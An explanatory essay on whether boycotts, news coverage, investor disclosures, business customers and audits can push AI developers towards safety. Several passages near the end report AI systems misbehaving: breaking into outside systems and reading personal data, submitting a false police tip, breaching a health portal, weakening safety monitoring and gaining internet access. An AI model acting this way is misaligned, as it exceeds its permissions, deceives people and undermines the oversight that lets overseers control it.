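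This part of the argument is weak, because a deterministic program can be consistently wrong. A developer can make a language model almost deterministic by having it always pick the most likely next word, but this doesn't make its answers true. Route planners may also have caused less trouble because they can do so little. But Marcus's case for a boycott requires only that current models are unsafe with the powers they have, and that neither developers nor governments are fixing this.

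Marcus wants developers to stop building, or at least releasing, "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He also wants them to stop giving it internet access. He does not seek a permanent ban and would end the boycott if the companies "get their house in order". These safety demands go much further than what QuitGPT asked of OpenAI.

### The French appeal

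Nearly 150 French public figures called for a boycott of consumer generative AI in *Le Monde* on 18 June 2026. They included the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Annie Ernaux, the comics artist Enki Bilal and a former culture minister, according to Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal... Près de 150 personnalités* (2026). They did not want to wait for lawmakers to act. They addressed the appeal to people who are not forced to use AI, according to Ground News' *IA Generative* (2026).

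Carbon (2026), in *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !*, mocked the signatories but set out several of their reasons. Clubic's reporting adds emotional dependence and copyright. These complaints call for quite different remedies:

| Concern | What the signatories object to | What might address it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Weaker thinking skills among young people, and emotional dependence | Different training for chatbots, or age limits |
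| Copyright | Companies' use of creative work without consent | Licences and payment |
| Jobs | The loss of millions of jobs, and less secure creative work | Labour law and agreements with employers |
| Environment | Data centres taking clean electricity that other sectors need | Energy policy and new power supplies |

Only the first row concerns how a model behaves. A developer can train a chatbot to discourage emotional reliance, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but that does not address the other three complaints. A wide range of complaints can attract more supporters, but no single concession will satisfy all of those supporters.

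In November several hundred scientists made a narrower request, asking French doctoral schools to support a boycott of generative AI in theses. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026) reported their complaints that AI was already writing or reviewing scientific papers, and that arguments were getting shakier and research less creative. The boycott targets how AI is used, so a doctoral school could adopt it without any developer's agreement, though it would have trouble checking whether students obeyed.

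No public figures show how many people stopped using AI because of Marcus or the French appeal. If 100,000 people had left ChatGPT, that would have been less than 0.01% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in September, too few to notice. The French government did not change direction. Ground News reported that it released €655 million to speed up the state's use of AI at about the time the appeal came out.

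### Many people want safer AI, but few boycott it

Support for safer AI is much wider than support for any boycott. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The 80% share represents more than 200 million people. QuitGPT counted four million participants by June 2026. Even if all of them were American adults who had left ChatGPT, they would equal about 2% of the number who favored keeping the rules.

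The other 98% may still have been sincere. They told Gallup what they wanted the government to do, not what they would give up themselves. Someone who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and gets no noticeable improvement in safety unless many others do the same, while a law would apply to everyone. A person can therefore sensibly support strict rules and keep using ChatGPT. But developers can see this too, and a survey result doesn't hurt their business unless it leads to votes, laws or cancellations.

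### The risk of punishing the more careful company

Safety campaigns often rely on what companies disclose, so the more open companies are easier to attack. Marcus used the words of an employee at Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework only because OpenAI had published one and rated its own model high risk. The index recommends that Mistral, in last place, publish a full framework, and nobody can accuse a company of breaking a framework it doesn't have. If honesty brings more criticism than silence, executives may say less about the dangers, and companies may hold back policies that are useful but incomplete.

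Campaigners can reduce this risk by praising partial progress, as animal-welfare groups do when a restaurant chain makes a limited promise. Laws such as SB 53 also help because they stop large developers from avoiding criticism by publishing nothing. Customers could also use the index to choose a safer company, but a campaign to buy from the top-ranked company would reward one that scored a C+ and weakened its pledge to pause.

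A boycott of every company avoids favouring one of them, but it also gives none of them a reason to do better than its rivals. Marcus could reply that no company is careful enough to deserve an exemption, and the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI both received for existential safety supports this view. One of the index's reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

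### Customers who can't leave and demands that are too broad

Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) objects to the French appeal on the grounds that the public is only part of the market for AI. For example, if consumers provide 40% of a developer's revenue and 5% of them leave, the developer loses 2% of its revenue, assuming those who leave spend as much as the others. The article also objects that people can avoid opening ChatGPT, but AI is in search engines, office software, customer service, phones and televisions too. People who stop using a chatbot may keep paying for the same developer's model through other software without knowing it.

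These points limit what a boycott can cost a developer, but a boycott can still be useful. Animal-welfare campaigns have won commitments from hundreds of food manufacturers, including some that sell mainly to other businesses. A boycott also doesn't need to be complete, since the company can see a cancelled subscription even if the person still gets AI-written search results. The appeal's exception for people who have to use AI is therefore reasonable.

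Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many critics' fears but argues that they "cannot boycott it out of existence". That is probably right, but it is a stronger objection to abolishing AI than to changing how companies test it. Marcus wants to change the testing, although on a very large scale.

His demand is hard to meet for a different reason. A company told to get its house in order can't know which test or safeguard would be enough, and critics can always say it needs to do more. When users wanted GPT-4o back, OpenAI knew what would satisfy them. A safety campaign could be nearly as clear if it asked for, say, an outside audit before each release, with the result published. Customers still couldn't check the audit, but they could see whether the company had published one.

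A broad demand makes more sense if it is really meant for governments. Marcus calls a boycott a last resort because he has lost faith in Washington, and the French signatories wanted people to act while lawmakers had not. A single company would find a pause especially hard to accept because its rivals could continue. A campaign could instead ask each developer to promise to pause if its main competitors do, which would require little of it until the others agreed. Developers in other countries could still continue. Marcus says it is time to "make a deal with China", which a company's customers cannot do.

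## How public anger could reach safety decisions through investors, business customers and the press

Customers can't inspect a chatbot's safety tests the way they can inspect the pictures in a game. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Customers may therefore have more influence through others who know more or spend more, such as journalists, investors and companies that buy AI in bulk.

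### Why refusing to buy works badly for safety

Safety is a credence quality, meaning that customers cannot readily judge it even after using a product. Better information would solve only part of this problem, because the people harmed are often not customers. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. Australian patients who had never used ChatGPT could not respond by cancelling a subscription.

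A boycott may also come too late to prevent the worst harms. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, cancelling a subscription afterwards would not undo the damage. Campaigners would have to organise the boycott beforehand, over a harm that might never happen.

Concern for reputation can also lead companies to favour work on faults that the public notices. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which helps to stop chatbots from giving offensive answers. Only one was about deliberately building deceptive models to study them, and none covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. A company worried mainly about embarrassing headlines would probably choose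 similar priorities. But companies leave some research unpublished, and reputation can't explain the whole pattern, because human feedback also makes chatbots more useful.

### A model of the press as a regulator

In 2024, reporting by Vox led OpenAI to remove contract clauses that barred departing employees from criticising the company. This matters for safety because former employees are among the few people who know how a developer tests its models. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, cite the case and use game theory to ask whether news coverage alone could make safe development profitable.

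The model has two groups, developers and users. In each round, one user meets one developer, who has built either an unsafe product or a safe one, which costs more to build. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the advice of a careful or a careless news source. The careful source investigates and passes the cost on to its readers. The careless source is free, but its advice is no better than a coin toss.

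The numbers below are those of one of their simulations, multiplied by 100. A developer earns 40 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 10. A user gains 40 from a safe product and loses 80 from an unsafe one. The careful source costs 5 and is right 90% of the time. On average, each side then gets:

| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
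|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 40 | −80 | 30 | 40 |
| Follow the careless source | 20 | −40 | 10 | 20 |
| Follow the careful source | 31 | −13 | 26 | 4 |

A developer does better with a safe product only when it meets users who follow the careful source. It follows from these payoffs that safety pays when

s × (2q − 1) × B > C

Here s is the share of users who follow the careful source, q is how often that source is right, B is what a developer earns from each adoption, and C is the extra cost of safety. With the numbers above, safety pays if more than 31% of users follow the careful source. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the share must be above 62.5%, and if it guesses at random, no share is large enough.

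In the model, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. If half of the products are safe, a user who follows the careful source gains 9 on average, while one who always adopts the product loses 20, so more users turn to careful reporting and developers have more reason to be safe. But once 95% of products are safe, always adopting earns 34 and following the careful source only 28.8. Users then stop paying for reporting, unsafe developers exploit their trust, and careful reporting becomes worth paying for again. The model keeps cycling and never settles on universal safety.

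Safe development can also collapse in the model. If fewer than about 30% of products are safe, even the careful source's readers lose on average, and users do best to refuse every product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than a million starting points, with the cost of careful reporting set at 10, and 38.6% of the runs ended with only unsafe products and no users. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals sometimes tried a new strategy at random, safe development could recover from this state, but not if safety cost more than about 25 or careful reporting more than about 35.

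The model shows that news coverage could work as a regulator under certain conditions, but not that it does. An accuracy of 90% seems high given how much of a developer's testing is secret. In the model, each user also follows only one source, and the careful source's mistakes are random, whereas real outlets can be biased for or against AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

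They also assume that an unsafe product harms the person who uses it. If the user still gains 40 and someone else suffers the harm, always adopting earns 40 every time, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay for careful reporting and developers have no reason to spend money on safety. Grok's image tool came close to this, since the users who asked for sexualised images got what they wanted. Real people do care about strangers, as that outcry showed, but the assumption fits a health chatbot that gives its users bad advice much better than an AI system that helps someone build a weapon.

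### Do incidents change what companies tell investors?

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held legally liable if the warnings mislead. If AI incidents became expensive for companies, they would probably change their warnings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and checked whether a company had warned about that type of risk before an incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing after the incident.

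They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

| Warning before the incident | Warning afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies rarely changed their warnings in response to an incident. Companies that had not already warned of that type of risk added a warning only 9% of the time. Those with an existing warning usually left it unchanged or reworded it without adding anything new about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

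Companies warned investors about the type of risk involved, either before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. A company has no reason to warn investors about a harm that costs it nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm spread across the whole public rarely gives anyone a claim, while a person who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can sue or complain to a regulator.

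Warnings became more common. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began warning about AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, rather than after their own incidents. General attention to AI, or new laws, probably had more effect than any one scandal.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting, though it agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The databases depend on news reports, so they miss incidents the press didn't cover. The study also measured what companies wrote, not what the incidents cost them. A company the size of Alphabet could lose millions over an incident and still reasonably decide it was too small to mention. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the results because both were private.

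### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages described risks that could harm the company's "reputation and brand" or its finances, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The filing did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares.

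Concern for reputation doesn't always push a company towards more safety, since some of the reputational risks Anthropic disclosed came from its own caution. The company warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

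Anthropic depends most on its business customers. They provided 80% of its business in mid-2026, according to eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. eMarketer expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly that year, against 30% for ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. One customer that spends $100,000 a year brings in about as much as 417 people who each pay $20 a month. It can also negotiate its contract and ask for evidence of testing, which an individual subscriber can't do.

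But businesses have their own priorities. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were objecting to the price of AI, and one executive called the risk of those companies switching to cheaper models "existential". A bank will want Claude to keep its data private and avoid mistakes in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a biological attack that could happen anywhere.

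Investors similarly overlook some of the harm an accident could do, because they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. They would lose money on a safeguard that removed the risk for $20 billion a year, even though it would prevent far more than that in expected damage. Insurance might close part of this gap, but Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

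Shareholders who wanted more safety could do little beyond selling their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the directors. This arrangement also protects the company from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. Nor does Anthropic urgently need investors' money. Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, though it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing.

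Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* warned that developers might regret ignoring public dislike once they had shareholders to answer to. Investors were not put off at first. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, the Associated Press reported.

### How customers reacted to the incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed serious incidents in 2026, which offer a rough test of whether safety failures drive customers away. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read someone's personal information. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic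 model had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation, ABC News reported. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune, and soon afterwards described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring.

Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% between July and September, to $16.8 billion. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributed this to unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' concerns about data storage and perhaps the season. Businesses can reduce their use of Claude fairly quickly, as Mills noted, so a widespread loss of trust should have shown up in the figures.

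A smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 50%, the incidents cost Anthropic about $580 million that quarter, but that loss would have looked the same as one caused by an unpopular model. The quarter also ended only three weeks after the last of these disclosures, and a large company can take months to change supplier. OpenAI is harder to judge because it has no public shareholders and announces its user numbers too rarely to show a reaction to any one incident.

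Officials and the companies reacted more visibly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such a pause is among the most expensive measures that safety campaigners ask for, but this one is not evidence of customer pressure, because OpenAI needed to contain the model and find the fault whether or not any customer complained.

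Fear of losing customers later may still have influenced both companies. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said a model's failures could hurt investors through lost trust among business customers, legal liability and regulation. These risks can reinforce one another, since an official inquiry gives a cautious business another reason to delay signing a contract.

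### When honesty is punished

Companies that publish safety policies or report their own incidents are easier to attack. Suppose a company would lose $50 million by disclosing an incident, and $200 million if it hid the incident and someone found out. On those numbers alone, hiding it is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

Disclosing AI risks may hurt companies less than they fear. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. The disclosure may not be the cause, because large technology companies make most of the disclosures and a single incident matters less to them anyway.

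Critics can also make it safer for companies to report failures honestly by directing their anger at the failure, a delay in reporting it or a weak response, rather than at the report itself. But the public can only reward honesty it can recognise, and a company with no reported incidents may have excellent safeguards or may not have looked for problems. Outside inspection could help distinguish the two.

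### Audits and published safety frameworks

When a developer publishes a safety framework, critics can compare its specific promises with what it does. The Midas Project did this when it accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. That law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers.

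Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Bad publicity from a violation could cost such a company far more than the fine, so the law will probably work better if journalists and customers watch for violations. Mining offers a precedent for improving safety through disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a model's hidden tendency to deceive is harder to measure than injuries are.

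A framework also can't show whether the company did what it promised. To check this, Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts examine confidential information and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company finances. The auditors would examine finished products, but also how a company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, and nobody can yet carry out the top two. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company.

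In terms of the media model, a published audit would make careful reporting easier and more accurate. A journalist who can't inspect an AI model could still report an auditor's finding that a company had skipped a promised test. If audits raised the accuracy of reporting from 70% to 90%, the share of users who would need to follow the reporting for safety to be profitable would fall by half, from 62.5% to 31%.

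Audits can also fail, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise it, and a conclusion can go out of date within days of a change to the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and state when their findings expire. Anthropic has taken a partial step in this direction by giving six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts such evaluators but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does.

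Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Business customers elsewhere could make an audit a condition of their contracts without waiting for a similar law.
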